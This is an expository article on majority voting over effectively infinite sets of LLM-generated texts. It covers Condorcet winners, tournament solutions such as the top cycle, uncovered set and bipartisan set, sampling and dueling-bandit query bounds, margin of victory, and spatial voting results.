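# Majority-based collective choice over an effectively infinite set of responses: what sampled comparisons can guarantee

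## Majority choice when the options are texts nobody can list

In majority-based collective choice, a group picks one of several options by comparing them two at a time. For each pair, the group finds out which option more members prefer, and a rule then uses the results to choose a winner. The idea goes back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

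For most of its history, the theory took the options as fixed in advance. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where the ballot offered the status quo or a clean break, so nobody could vote for anything in between, however popular it might have been. Large language models loosen this restriction because they can write new proposals on request. The options then become texts, such as policy statements or answers to a question, and there are far too many to put on a ballot.

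### Majorities, winners and cycles

Majority rule has an unusually strong justification when there are only two options, but problems arise with three or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favor.

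Voters choose among alternatives, also called responses when they are texts that answer a prompt. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst. The majority margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x to y, minus one half, so 60 percent support means a margin of 0.1. (Some authors instead use "margin" for the difference in head counts.) If the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two alternatives equal, no pair can tie. The full record of which alternative beats which is then a tournament, as in a round-robin where every player meets every other. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein use this term in *Tournament Solutions*, as does most of the field.

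A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats A by 13 votes to 8, D by 14 to 7, and B by 11 to 10, so C is the Condorcet winner even though A and B each get more first-place rankings than C. Whether C should win is disputed. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda would have counted the size of the victories as well as their number, which puts B first.

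Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to argue about. Take a library board with three members and three draft answers to the question of Sunday opening:

- x: open every Sunday and raise fees a little to pay for it;
- y: open one Sunday a month at no extra cost;
- z: stay closed on Sundays and open later on weekdays.

The first member ranks them x, y, z. The second ranks them y, z, x. The third dislikes half measures and ranks them z, x, y.

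| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | y | x | x, by 2 to 1 |
| y or z | y | y | z | y, by 2 to 1 |
| z or x | x | z | z | z, by 2 to 1 |

Each member ranks the drafts consistently, but the majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. This is Condorcet's paradox, and a loop of preferences like this is called a majority cycle. Whichever draft the board adopts, there is another draft that two of its three members prefer.

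With enough voters, majority rule alone places no restriction on which alternative beats which in each pair. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) restates David McGarvey's 1953 theorem that every tournament is the majority record of some set of voters with ordinary rankings. McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair of alternatives. Small committees are more constrained, since three voters can produce every tournament on seven alternatives but not every tournament on eight.

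*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes that a Condorcet winner can exist even when the majority relation as a whole is not a ranking. For example, a fourth draft that beat x, y and z would be the Condorcet winner even though those three form a cycle. For cases with no Condorcet winner, theorists have devised tournament solutions, which are rules that pick a non-empty set of winners from any tournament.

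### A list too long to write

All of these definitions refer to every alternative. A Condorcet winner, for example, must beat all the others, including the ones nobody has thought of. This requirement causes no difficulty on a ballot with four names.

The possible texts are too many to list, even when their length is fixed. If a response must have exactly 100 words and the writer has a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10<sup>300</sup> makes sense, 10<sup>100</sup> sensible responses remain, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A length limit therefore makes the set finite but still far too large to list. Papers describe such sets differently. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing (Full Version)* (2025) posits an infinite set of possible paragraphs and adds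 that in practice the set is finite, consisting of those that people propose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the space of responses "effectively unbounded", which is probably the most useful phrase.

The main question is how the number of comparisons needed to find a winner depends on the number of alternatives. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, count the questions it takes to learn what each of n voters thinks about every pair among k alternatives, if one infers nothing from earlier answers, as n × k(k − 1)/2. For 100 voters and 16 texts this is 12,000 questions, which is many but conceivable. For 10<sup>100</sup> texts, nobody could ask that many. Finding only the winner can take fewer questions, but confirming that a given text is the Condorcet winner requires comparing it with each of its rivals,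 so the number of comparisons still grows at least linearly with the number of texts. A bound that grew logarithmically would be manageable for 10<sup>100</sup> texts (the base-2 logarithm is about 332), but not for a truly infinite set. A bound that didn't depend on the number of alternatives would be better still, but it requires a weaker definition of a winner.

### Drawing texts and asking voters

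When nobody can list the alternatives, a procedure needs another way to reach them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) models this access as queries. A generative query returns one alternative, drawn at random by a generator from a fixed probability distribution D. The generator could be, for example, a language model that answers the same prompt repeatedly. The procedure starts with no information about D and gets it only from these draws.

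A comparison query asks which of two alternatives is preferred. In the model of Chooi and colleagues, a single named voter answers it. Other work considers a query that returns the verdict of the whole majority, which is much more informative but takes much more work to answer when the group is large. Chooi and colleagues look for a statement that no sizeable minority has grounds to veto, not for a majority winner, and they object that majority rules can let a bare majority override a minority. But their two queries work just as well for majority rules.

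Fish and colleagues use the word "generative" in a stronger sense. Their query takes a group of people and returns the statement that is best for the group by a stated measure, such as the welfare of its least satisfied member. A procedure that can use this query doesn't have to rely on luck to find good texts. Chooi and colleagues regard the query as much harder to implement than a random draw. From here on, "generative query" means a random draw.

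### Where the errors come in

A procedure that works through these queries can go wrong, however careful the voting, because the right response was never generated. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, drafts group statements from the members' opinions. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the system samples 16 statements from a language model, ranks them using a model of each member's preferences, and keeps one by a voting rule. The members then vote on four statements produced this way. Suppose the generator produces the kind of text the group would like best only once in a hundred draws. The chance that 16 draws all miss it is 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 85 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 draws.

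Even when all the responses are available, the library board may not have compared the pair that matters. Sixteen texts make 120 pairs. Suppose the board finds that x beats y and y beats z, then runs out of time. x looks like the winner, even though z might beat x in a direct vote. McGarvey's theorem shows that every pattern of majorities can occur, so the results for the pairs already compared never logically determine the result for a pair that hasn't been. Inferring that result requires an assumption about people's preferences, which may be false.

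The remaining error is sampling noise. The procedure generated the responses and compared the right pair, but it sampled only some of the voters, and their majority happened to differ from the majority of all voters.

Reducing one of these errors can leave fewer answers for reducing another. With 12,000 answers, a procedure that generates 16 texts can ask 100 voters about each pair. If it generates 50 texts, to lower the risk of missing a good one, there are 1,225 pairs and fewer than ten answers for each. It can instead skip most of the pairs and collect more answers on the rest, which reduces noise but leaves the skipped pairs uncompared. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem in training language models on human feedback, where sparse comparisons from a few evaluators must generalize to unseen responses, unseen prompts and a wider population.

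### A random voter is a biased coin

Machine learning has a well-developed theory of noisy comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, called "arms", from a set and sees which one wins. The outcome is random, and arm i beats arm j with some unknown probability q. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field.

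George and Dimitrakakis explain how dueling bandits relate to voting. If we pick a voter uniformly at random and ask whether she prefers x or y, the probability q that she answers x equals the share of voters who prefer x. The answer is random to us even if each voter's opinion is fixed, because we don't know whom we will draw. The quantity q − 1/2, which Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) call the gap in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, is therefore the majority margin. This means an algorithm for dueling bandits can also serve as a polling method for any voting rule that needs only the vote shares for each pair.

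Close contests therefore take many more answers to settle. In a city that divides in the same proportions as the 21 voters above, C's margin over D is 1/6, and a poll of about two dozen random voters names the right winner of that pair 95 percent of the time. C's margin over B is 1/42, and the same reliability takes about 1,200 voters, because a margin seven times smaller needs roughly fifty times as many answers. Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² answers to tell an electorate that splits 1/2 + ε to 1/2 − ε from one with the reverse split, with a probability of error below δ. At an exact tie, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, no finite number of random answers is enough to settle the contest.

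The correspondence is not exact, because electorates are only a special case of dueling bandits. A dueling bandit may contain three arms that beat one another in a circle with certainty, which voters with rankings cannot produce. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in such a circle, so the three vote shares add up to at most 2, and the smallest majority is at most two thirds. The library board is exactly at this limit. A method that works for every dueling bandit therefore works for voters too, but a proof that some bandit problem is hard may rely on an example that no electorate could produce. Real populations are also finite. If no voter answers the same question twice, the uncertainty about a pair disappears once everybody has answered, which is practical in a committee but not in a country.

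### What a guarantee could promise

The most demanding guarantee is that, with high probability, the procedure returns the exact winner, meaning the text that beats every other text. Such a text may not exist, because majority preferences can cycle. An infinite set may also have no winner even when voters agree, for instance if everyone always prefers a slightly longer text. Halpern and colleagues stress that generated responses also cluster, so that one substantive answer appears in many paraphrases. Voters will hardly care which paraphrase they get, so the margins between paraphrases will be close to zero. A procedure that must find the exact winner could therefore use nearly all its questions to decide between wordings such as "begin" and "start".

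A weaker guarantee is that the returned text would probably not lose a majority vote to a fresh draw from the generator's distribution D. A sample can test this guarantee because it covers only the texts the generator is likely to produce, not every possible text. However, the guarantee now depends on the generator. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Suppose the voters regard all the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, which makes the insult the exact winner. A neutral summary loses to only one draw in a hundred, so a guarantee against 99 percent of D would accept it. Here the weaker guarantee at least allows the better outcome, but it would be worth very little with a generator that seldom wrote anything decent.

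Another option is to choose a lottery over texts instead of a single text. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) defines the von Neumann winner, also known as a maximal lottery, as a lottery whose draw has at least an even chance of beating any fixed alternative in a duel. One always exists for a finite list. The library board could draw x, y or z with probability 1/3 each. Against a fixed x, a draw of x counts as one half, a draw of y wins with probability 1/3 (the chance that a random member prefers y to x), and a draw of z wins with probability 2/3. The average is exactly one half, and by symmetry the same holds against y and z.

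The last option is a small winning set, a short list of texts such that, for any rival text, most voters prefer at least one item on the list to it. For the board, x and y form such a set, because the only rival is z and two of the three members prefer y to z. The board would still have to choose between x and y to decide what to do on Sundays, but it would know that no majority prefers z to both.

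## What tournament solutions select, and what sampling does to them

A sample of texts forms a smaller tournament. The winners that a rule selects from it may not be among those the same rule selects from the full tournament. How much the two sets of winners can differ depends on the rule.

Suppose a committee of three ranks four drafts. One member ranks them a, b, c, d, another ranks them b, c, d, a, and the third ranks them c, d, a, b. By majority, a beats b; b beats c and d; c beats a and d; and d beats a. Every contest ends 2 to 1 except c against d, where all three members prefer c. Each draft loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner.

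### Six rules for picking winners

The top cycle is the smallest set of alternatives in which every member beats everything outside the set. An alternative belongs to it exactly when it can reach each of the others along a chain of majority wins. Draft d beats only a, but a beats b and b beats c, so d reaches them all. Each of the other three drafts also reaches all the others, so the top cycle is {a, b, c, d}. It includes d even though the whole committee prefers c to d. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, consider this defect tolerable. They argue that unanimous preferences become rare as the electorate grows, and that most real elections have a Condorcet winner, which is then the only member of the top cycle.

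The uncovered set is stricter. One alternative covers another if it beats that alternative and everything that alternative beats. Here c covers d, because c beats both d and a, the only draft that d beats. Nothing covers a, b or c, so the uncovered set is {a, b, c}.

Equivalently, an alternative is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other one in at most two steps. To see why, suppose x beats y but doesn't cover it. Then y beats some z that x doesn't beat, so z beats x, and y reaches x through z. Draft a reaches c in two steps, through b. Draft d needs three steps to reach c, so it is covered. According to the handbook chapter by Brandt and colleagues, the uncovered set is the largest tournament solution that never selects an alternative when all voters prefer some other one. To avoid mistakes like choosing d, a rule must therefore choose from within the uncovered set.

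The Banks set comes from groups of alternatives that the majority ranks without a cycle and that no further alternative can join without creating one. The top alternative of each such group is a Banks winner. The example has three of these groups. The top alternative is b in {b, c, d}, c in {a, c, d}, and a in {a, b}, so the Banks set is {a, b, c}.

The Copeland set contains the alternatives with the most wins. Drafts b and c have two wins each and the others have one, so the Copeland set is {b, c}. The Slater set contains the top alternative of every ranking that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible. The ranking b, c, d, a disagrees with the majority only on a against b, and every other ranking disagrees on more pairs, so the Slater set is {b}.

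Finally, the bipartisan set contains every alternative that has a positive probability in the maximal lottery, computed here from wins and losses and not the size of the majorities. In the example, the lottery gives probability 1/3 to each of a, b and c, so the bipartisan set is {a, b, c}. An alternative drawn from this lottery beats d two times in three, and is as likely to win as to lose against each of a, b and c.

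### How the winning sets nest

The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, since an alternative that reaches all others in two steps certainly reaches them. The other four sets always lie inside the uncovered set. In each case the reason is that if y covers x, then y could take x's place and do better:

- Copeland: y beats everything that x beats, and x too, so y has more wins.
- Banks: if x is at the top of a group without cycles, y beats the whole group and could join it above x. The group was therefore not complete.
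- Slater: if x is at the top of a ranking, swapping x and y loses no agreement with the majority and gains one, on the pair x and y itself.
- Bipartisan: an alternative with positive probability breaks exactly even against the lottery. If x were one, y would do strictly better than x and would beat the lottery, which nothing can do.

Within the uncovered set, the rules can select sets with no alternatives in common. The smallest tournament whose Banks and Copeland sets are disjoint has 13 alternatives. For Banks and Slater, the smallest known example has 14. Whether the Banks and bipartisan sets could be disjoint remained open for decades, until Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, built a tournament of 36 alternatives in which nine form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set. Each of the nine has 19 wins and each of the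 27 has 17, so every Banks winner has fewer wins than average.

Such tournaments are carefully constructed, and this one is unlikely to arise in a real committee. But because they exist, we can't assume that the choices of reasonable rules will always overlap.

### Leaving texts out

Now suppose the generator produced only three of the four drafts. With three alternatives, the six rules always agree, because either one alternative beats both others and wins alone, or the three form a cycle and, by symmetry, all win.

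| Missing draft | Results among the rest | Winners under every rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | b beats c and d | b |
| b | c beats a and d | c |
| c | a beats b, b beats d, d beats a | a, b, d |
| d | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | a, b, c |

The third row is the worrying one because, without c, draft d joins a cycle and becomes a winner, although every committee member would have preferred c. All six rules produce the same result here, so the error comes from the sample and a better rule wouldn't help.

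Some conclusions survive sampling. A Condorcet winner of the full tournament wins in every sample that contains it. Similarly, if c covers d in the full tournament, it covers d in any sample that contains both. Including c in the sample is therefore enough to exclude every text it covers, under every rule except the top cycle. However, a text that is uncovered in the full tournament can become covered in a sample. Draft a is uncovered only because it beats b, and in a sample without b it loses to every other draft.

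The top cycle has a different kind of guarantee. If a sample contains at least one member of the full top cycle, then every response in the sample's top cycle also belongs to the full top cycle, because the sampled members beat every sampled response outside it. The other rules always choose from the sample's top cycle, so the guarantee covers their winners too. The guarantee is weaker when the full top cycle is larger. In the example, the full top cycle contains all four drafts, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of them.

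A rule can select different winners from a sample even if the sample contains all the original winners and misses only losers. Deleting d, which is in neither set, changes the Copeland set from {b, c} to {a, b, c} and the Slater set from {b} to {a, b, c}. The uncovered set and the Banks set do not change in this example, but they do in a five-alternative example that Brandt and colleagues give in the handbook. There both rules select four alternatives, and after the fifth is deleted they select only three of those four.

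The top cycle and the bipartisan set never fail this test. They satisfy a condition called stability, which *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) analyses in detail. A rule is stable if it selects a set X from each of two lists exactly when it selects X from the two lists combined. One direction implies that deleting losers doesn't change the selection. The other is useful when texts are drawn in batches. If the rule selects the same set X from two overlapping batches, it also selects X from the combined list, so there is no need to compare the losers of one batch with the losers of the other. For the top cycle, this holds because every member of X beats every loser in both batches.

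Stability still requires the sample to contain every winner. Of the four samples in the table, only the last one does, for the bipartisan set. A procedure can't determine from its sample alone that the sample contains every winner.

### Copies and new arrivals

Paraphrases affect some rules more than others. Suppose the generator returns a in two versions, a₁ and a₂. Both beat b and lose to c and d, and a₁ narrowly beats a₂. Draft c now has three wins and b still has two, so the Copeland set shrinks from {b, c} to {c}. With ten versions of a, c would have 11 wins and b would still have two, even though the committee's opinions of b and c have not changed. The Copeland score counts wins over texts, so a generator that repeats an idea gives extra wins to whatever beats that idea.

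The Slater set is vulnerable in the same way. With two versions of a, it grows from {b} to {b, c}, and with three it becomes {c}, because a ranking that puts b first contradicts the majority once for each version of a.

The uncovered set, the Banks set and the bipartisan set all become {a₁, b, c}. These rules are composition-consistent, which means they first choose among groups of similar alternatives and then choose the best members of the winning groups. Alternatives in a group are similar if they all have the same results against everything outside it. The top cycle picks the right groups but can keep all their members, and in the example it selects both versions of a.

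Real paraphrases satisfy this definition only roughly. If a narrowly beats b, a clumsier wording of a may lose to b, and the two versions then no longer count as a group. Composition-consistency therefore protects against repetition only if differences in wording don't flip any majority.

Adding a text that is not a copy can also overturn a result. If someone adds a draft e that beats a, b, c and d, then e is the Condorcet winner. All six rules then drop all their earlier winners, because each selects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

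Under the Copeland rule, even a weak newcomer can decide the outcome. Suppose e beats b and loses to the other three. Its loss to c gives c a third win while b stays at two, so c becomes the only Copeland winner. The bipartisan set does not change. Brandt and colleagues, in their paper on stability, quote the result that a new alternative enters the bipartisan set if and only if it would beat a draw from the existing lottery more often than it would lose to it. In the example, a newcomer has to beat at least two of a, b and c, and e beats only b. The top cycle is easier to enter, because a newcomer needs to beat only one member.

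### Large random tournaments

A guarantee that an alternative lies in the top cycle rules nothing out when the top cycle contains every alternative. Fey's *Choosing from a Large Tournament* shows that this is the normal case for large tournaments in one simple model, where a fair coin decides each pair independently and all tournaments on n alternatives are therefore equally likely. As n grows, the probability that the Banks set contains every alternative approaches one. The Banks set lies inside both the uncovered set and the top cycle, so they also contain every alternative whenever it does.

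A short calculation shows why this happens for the uncovered set. With 50 alternatives, y covers x if y beats x and none of the other 48 both loses to x and beats y. The probability that y beats x is 1/2. Each of the other 48 does both with probability 1/4, so the chance that none does is (3/4)<sup>48</sup>. The chance that y covers x is therefore 1/2 × (3/4)<sup>48</sup>, or about one in two million. There are 2,450 ordered pairs, so the chance that any alternative covers another is at most about 0.12 percent.

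Fey's proof for the Banks set uses a similar idea but is more involved. An alternative x beats about half of the others, and these contain many separate groups without cycles, each with roughly log₂ n members. The alternative x is a Banks winner if, for at least one of these groups, no alternative beats both x and every member of the group. Each group has a fixed chance of meeting this condition, and the number of groups grows almost as fast as n, so the probability that all of them fail to meet it quickly becomes tiny.

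The Copeland set almost never contains every alternative, since they would all need exactly the same number of wins. Fey warns against reading much into this, because the best alternative's lead over the second best is almost always a negligible fraction of n, so there is little reason to think that the winner is much better.

The bipartisan set contains half of the alternatives on average over all tournaments. Brandt and colleagues explain why in their paper on stability. For any tournament and any alternative x, reversing all of x's results gives a second tournament, and the bipartisan set includes x in exactly one of the two. Since both tournaments are equally likely, x is selected half the time. Brandt and colleagues also prove that every stable rule selects x in at least one of the two tournaments. Unfortunately, this means that any rule that ignores missing losers must keep at least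 half of the alternatives on average.

| Rule | Winners in the example | Deleting a loser | Adding copies | Average share selected, uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | no effect | same groups win, often with all their copies | nearly all |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c | can change the winners | best copies of the same groups win | nearly all |
| Banks set | a, b, c | can change the winners | best copies of the same groups win | nearly all |
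| Bipartisan set | a, b, c | no effect | best copies of the same groups win | half |
| Copeland set | b, c | can change the winners | can change which group wins | at most half |
| Slater set | b | can change the winners | can change which group wins | at most half |

Some answers are better than others and should win majorities more often than a coin flip would. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, therefore let each pair have its own probability. They assume only that the outcomes are independent across pairs and that every alternative has at least some probability p of beating any other.

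Under this model, the top cycle still contains every alternative with probability approaching one, provided that p shrinks more slowly than 1/n. This 1/n threshold can't be improved, because if the alternatives have a natural order and each upset has probability at most c/n, the best alternative beats all the others with probability about e<sup>−c</sup> or more, and is then the only member of the top cycle.

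The threshold for the uncovered set is higher. This set contains every alternative, again with probability approaching one, if p stays above a value slightly larger than √(2 ln n / n), because each of the n − 2 other alternatives supplies a two-step path between a given pair with probability at least p². If there is a natural order and upsets have a probability below 0.6 √(ln n / n), the uncovered set almost surely excludes at least one alternative. For 1,000 alternatives, these two values are about 12 and 5 percent. In simulations by Saile and Suksompong where the weaker alternative won each contest with a probability of 30 percent, the uncovered set almost never excluded anything once there were 100 alternatives.

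This formula should not be applied to all possible texts, because it assumes independence and so gives each text a separate chance to supply a two-step path. With 10<sup>100</sup> texts, it would give the absurd result that the uncovered set contains everything even if the worst text had only a 10<sup>−48</sup> chance of beating the best. In reality, gibberish loses to practically every sensible answer, and a paraphrase mostly wins and loses together with the original.

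The models also leave out the voters, and when majorities come from voters' rankings, the results for different pairs are not independent. Fey cites a 1981 result by Colin Bell that the top cycle still almost surely contains every alternative if each voter's ranking is completely random, and conjectures that the same holds for the Banks set. But such rankings are also a poor description of an electorate. Fey notes that simulations of spatial models, where voters and alternatives are points and voters prefer whatever is nearer, have found the uncovered set and the bipartisan set to be quite selective.

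Seedig (2014) concludes in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* that the theoretical results are far more negative than the evidence from data and simulations. He reports that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real elections. He also looked for groups whose members all have the same results against outsiders. In uniformly random tournaments, the chance of finding such a group goes to zero as the number of alternatives grows. In simulated tournaments with 30 alternatives and five voters in a two-dimensional spatial model, 90 percent had one, and all did with larger electorates. Not all of these groups are near-copies, since the alternatives that lose to a Condorcet winner also form such a group. Still, the uniform model rules out the kind of repetition that a language model produces, so Fey's theorem is better read as a warning about unstructured majorities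 than as a forecast for generated texts.

### How many wrong comparisons a result can survive

So far the comparisons themselves have been correct. Sampling noise can reverse some of them, and one would like to know how much damage that does. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, propose a measure. The margin of victory of a winner is the smallest number of comparisons that one must reverse to remove it from the winning set. For a loser, it is minus the smallest number that would bring it in. (This is a different quantity from the majority margin, which concerns the votes on a single pair.)

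In the example, every margin under the uncovered set is 1 or −1. Reversing a against b makes b a Condorcet winner and removes a and c. Reversing b against c makes c a Condorcet winner and removes a and b. Draft d enters the set if c against d, b against d, or c against a is reversed, so an error in a contest between two other drafts can make it a winner.

A larger margin protects a winner against wrong records. If an alternative is a winner in the recorded tournament with a margin of victory of 5, and at most four records are wrong, it is also a winner in the true tournament. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) shows that reversing one comparison never changes a margin by more than 1, apart from the jump between 1 and −1. It also shows that under the top cycle, uncovered set, Banks set and Copeland set, an alternative never has a lower margin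 than one it covers. This makes the margin a sensible way to rank winners when a rule selects too many. The margin can't separate tied Copeland winners, though, because it is always 1 for them.

With 16 texts, eight well-chosen reversals among the 120 pairs are enough to remove any winner under each of these four rules, even a Condorcet winner. Entering the winning set can take fewer. One reversal brings any text into the top cycle, because it only has to beat one member. Four are always enough for the uncovered set, because every tournament of 16 contains a group of at most four texts that together beat all the rest. A text that beats the whole group therefore beats every other text either directly or through one intermediate text. For n texts, log₂ n reversals, rounded up, are enough, so 333 would bring even the worst of 10<sup>100</sup> texts into the uncovered set.

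These are worst cases, and they count all reversals equally. A random error is much more likely in a close contest than in a lopsided one. The 2019 paper by Brill and colleagues allows for this by giving each comparison a weight, such as its majority margin, and looking for the reversals with the smallest total weight. In the committee, c against d would have weight 1/2 and each of the other comparisons 1/6. The smallest total weight that makes d win therefore comes from reversing one of two close contests, b against d or c against a. A poll of random voters could get either of these wrong, but never c against d.

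The same method handles comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose the committee never compared b with c. If b would win, the uncovered set is {a, b, c}, and if c would win, it is {c}. Draft c is then a necessary winner, because the rule selects it either way. Drafts a and b are possible winners, and d cannot win. To find necessary and possible winners in larger cases, one can fill in the missing results arbitrarily, set the weight for reversing any known comparison prohibitively high, and compute the weighted margin of victory.

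Margin of victory measures a winner's robustness only to errors in comparisons among the sampled texts. Even if a Condorcet winner among 16 texts has the highest possible margin, a seventeenth text that beats all of them will replace it.

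## Majority choice on infinite sets when all preferences are known

If we knew how every voter ranked every possible alternative, each of the six rules would select at least one winner from a finite list but might select none from an infinite one.

Majority choice can fail to produce a winner even when all voters agree. Suppose the alternatives are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every voter prefers the larger of any two. Majority preference has no cycles, but no number beats all the others, because n + 1 beats n. The weaker rules fail as well. The uncovered set is empty because n + 1 also covers n. There is no top cycle either, because the numbers from n upwards beat all the rest, but so do the numbers from n + 1 upwards, so there is no smallest such set.

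The probabilities in any lottery over the numbers add up to one, so some number N is so large that the draw reaches it less than 1 percent of the time. N then beats the draw more than 99 percent of the time. Every lottery therefore loses to some fixed number, so no maximal lottery exists.

An infinite set may have no winner because every alternative loses to another, and this can happen even within a bounded range. Suppose every voter prefers larger numbers. If the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1, then 1 wins, but if 1 is removed, every remaining number loses to a larger one. Existence theorems for infinite sets therefore assume some form of compactness. On a line or in a plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. More generally, given a distance between alternatives, a set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to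 a member of the set.

### One dimension

Political scientists have studied majority choice over infinite sets since the 1940s, mostly with spatial models, in which each voter has an ideal point. Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) is a good introduction. The oldest result is Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948, which applies when alternatives lie on a line and voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning each voter likes alternatives less the further they lie from her ideal point in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the median ideal point is a Condorcet winner.

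Suppose the three members of a library board want the library to open on Sundays for 0, 2 and 6 hours respectively. Any proposal above 2 hours loses to 2, because the members who want 0 and 2 hours both prefer 2. Any proposal below 2 hours also loses to 2, because the members who want 2 and 6 hours both prefer 2. Although there are infinitely many possible proposals, asking each member how many hours they want is enough to identify the winner, without asking them to compare any proposals.

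This shortcut requires an ordering of the alternatives along which every voter's preferences are single-peaked. No such ordering exists for the three drafts in the board's earlier cycle. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three alternatives last, but each draft was some member's last choice, so none could be placed in the middle.

### Several dimensions

With a second dimension, there is usually no winner. In 1967, Charles Plott showed what conditions a winner requires. Miller's version assumes an odd number of voters who prefer points nearer their ideal points, with no two voters sharing an ideal point. One voter's ideal point must then be the winning point, and the other voters must form pairs so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through the winning point, on opposite sides of it. With three voters, this means that all three ideal points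 lie on one line, and a slight shift in one of them can leave no winner.

A larger electorate doesn't relax the requirement. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a continuum of voters. A point is a majority equilibrium only if, for every cone of directions from it, the share of voters who want to move in those directions equals the share who want to move in the opposite directions.

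Without a winner, majority preferences cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that in several dimensions these cycles are generally so large that a series of majority-supported steps can lead from almost any point to almost any other. The proof makes two weak assumptions, that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

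Suppose the library board now chooses both the Sunday hours and an annual fee, and a difference of one hour counts as much as a difference of one dollar. Voter 1 wants 3 hours and a $3 fee, voter 2 wants 7 hours and a $3 fee, and voter 3 wants 3 hours and a $6 fee. The table gives the distance of each proposal from each voter's ideal.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who prefers it to the one above |
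|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, $4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | |
| 5 hours, $5.25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | voters 2 and 3 |
| 1.5 hours, $5.50 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 | voters 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 hours, $1 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 | voters 1 and 2 |
| 7 hours, $8.50 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 | voters 2 and 3 |

Four majority votes have taken the board from a reasonable compromise to a proposal that all three members like less. A chair who knew everyone's preferences could arrange this by choosing the order of the votes. In such a space, the top cycle contains almost every proposal, and McKelvey concludes that the top cycle is useless as a rule for choosing.

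A similar result can hold even when the set of options is finite. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) considers the ways of assigning objects to people and proves that one can get from almost any assignment to almost any other through steps that a majority at least weakly supports.

### How far the chaos reaches

McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a path exists but gives little information about its length, which Miller explains with a construction called the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A Condorcet winner exists only if all median lines pass through one point. Otherwise, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. For the library board, the yolk is the circle of radius 1 around the starting proposal of 4 hours and $4.

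A point beats every other point that is more than two yolk radii further from the centre. Each majority step can therefore move outwards by at most two radii, so any point that beats the centre lies within two radii of it. In the table, the distance from the centre grows from 0 to 1.6, 2.9, 3.9 and 5.4. If the yolk is small, a chair needs a great many steps to move the outcome far from the centre. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to steer a vote towards the centre than away from it.

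The uncovered set also stays near the centre. Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) show in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* that in the plane it lies within 3.7 yolk radii of the yolk's centre, a slight improvement on McKelvey's bound of four. The bound doesn't help with three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, because the uncovered set is the whole triangle. But the yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows. In *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003) study voters drawn at random from a symmetric distribution in several dimensions. With probability one, no finite electorate drawn this way has an unbeaten point, but its uncovered set closes in on the centre of the distribution as the electorate grows.

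For the question of what one can guarantee, I would weigh this result more heavily than McKelvey's.

An exact winner almost never exists in several dimensions. But if opinion is roughly symmetric, a large electorate has a central region whose best points lose only to nearby points.

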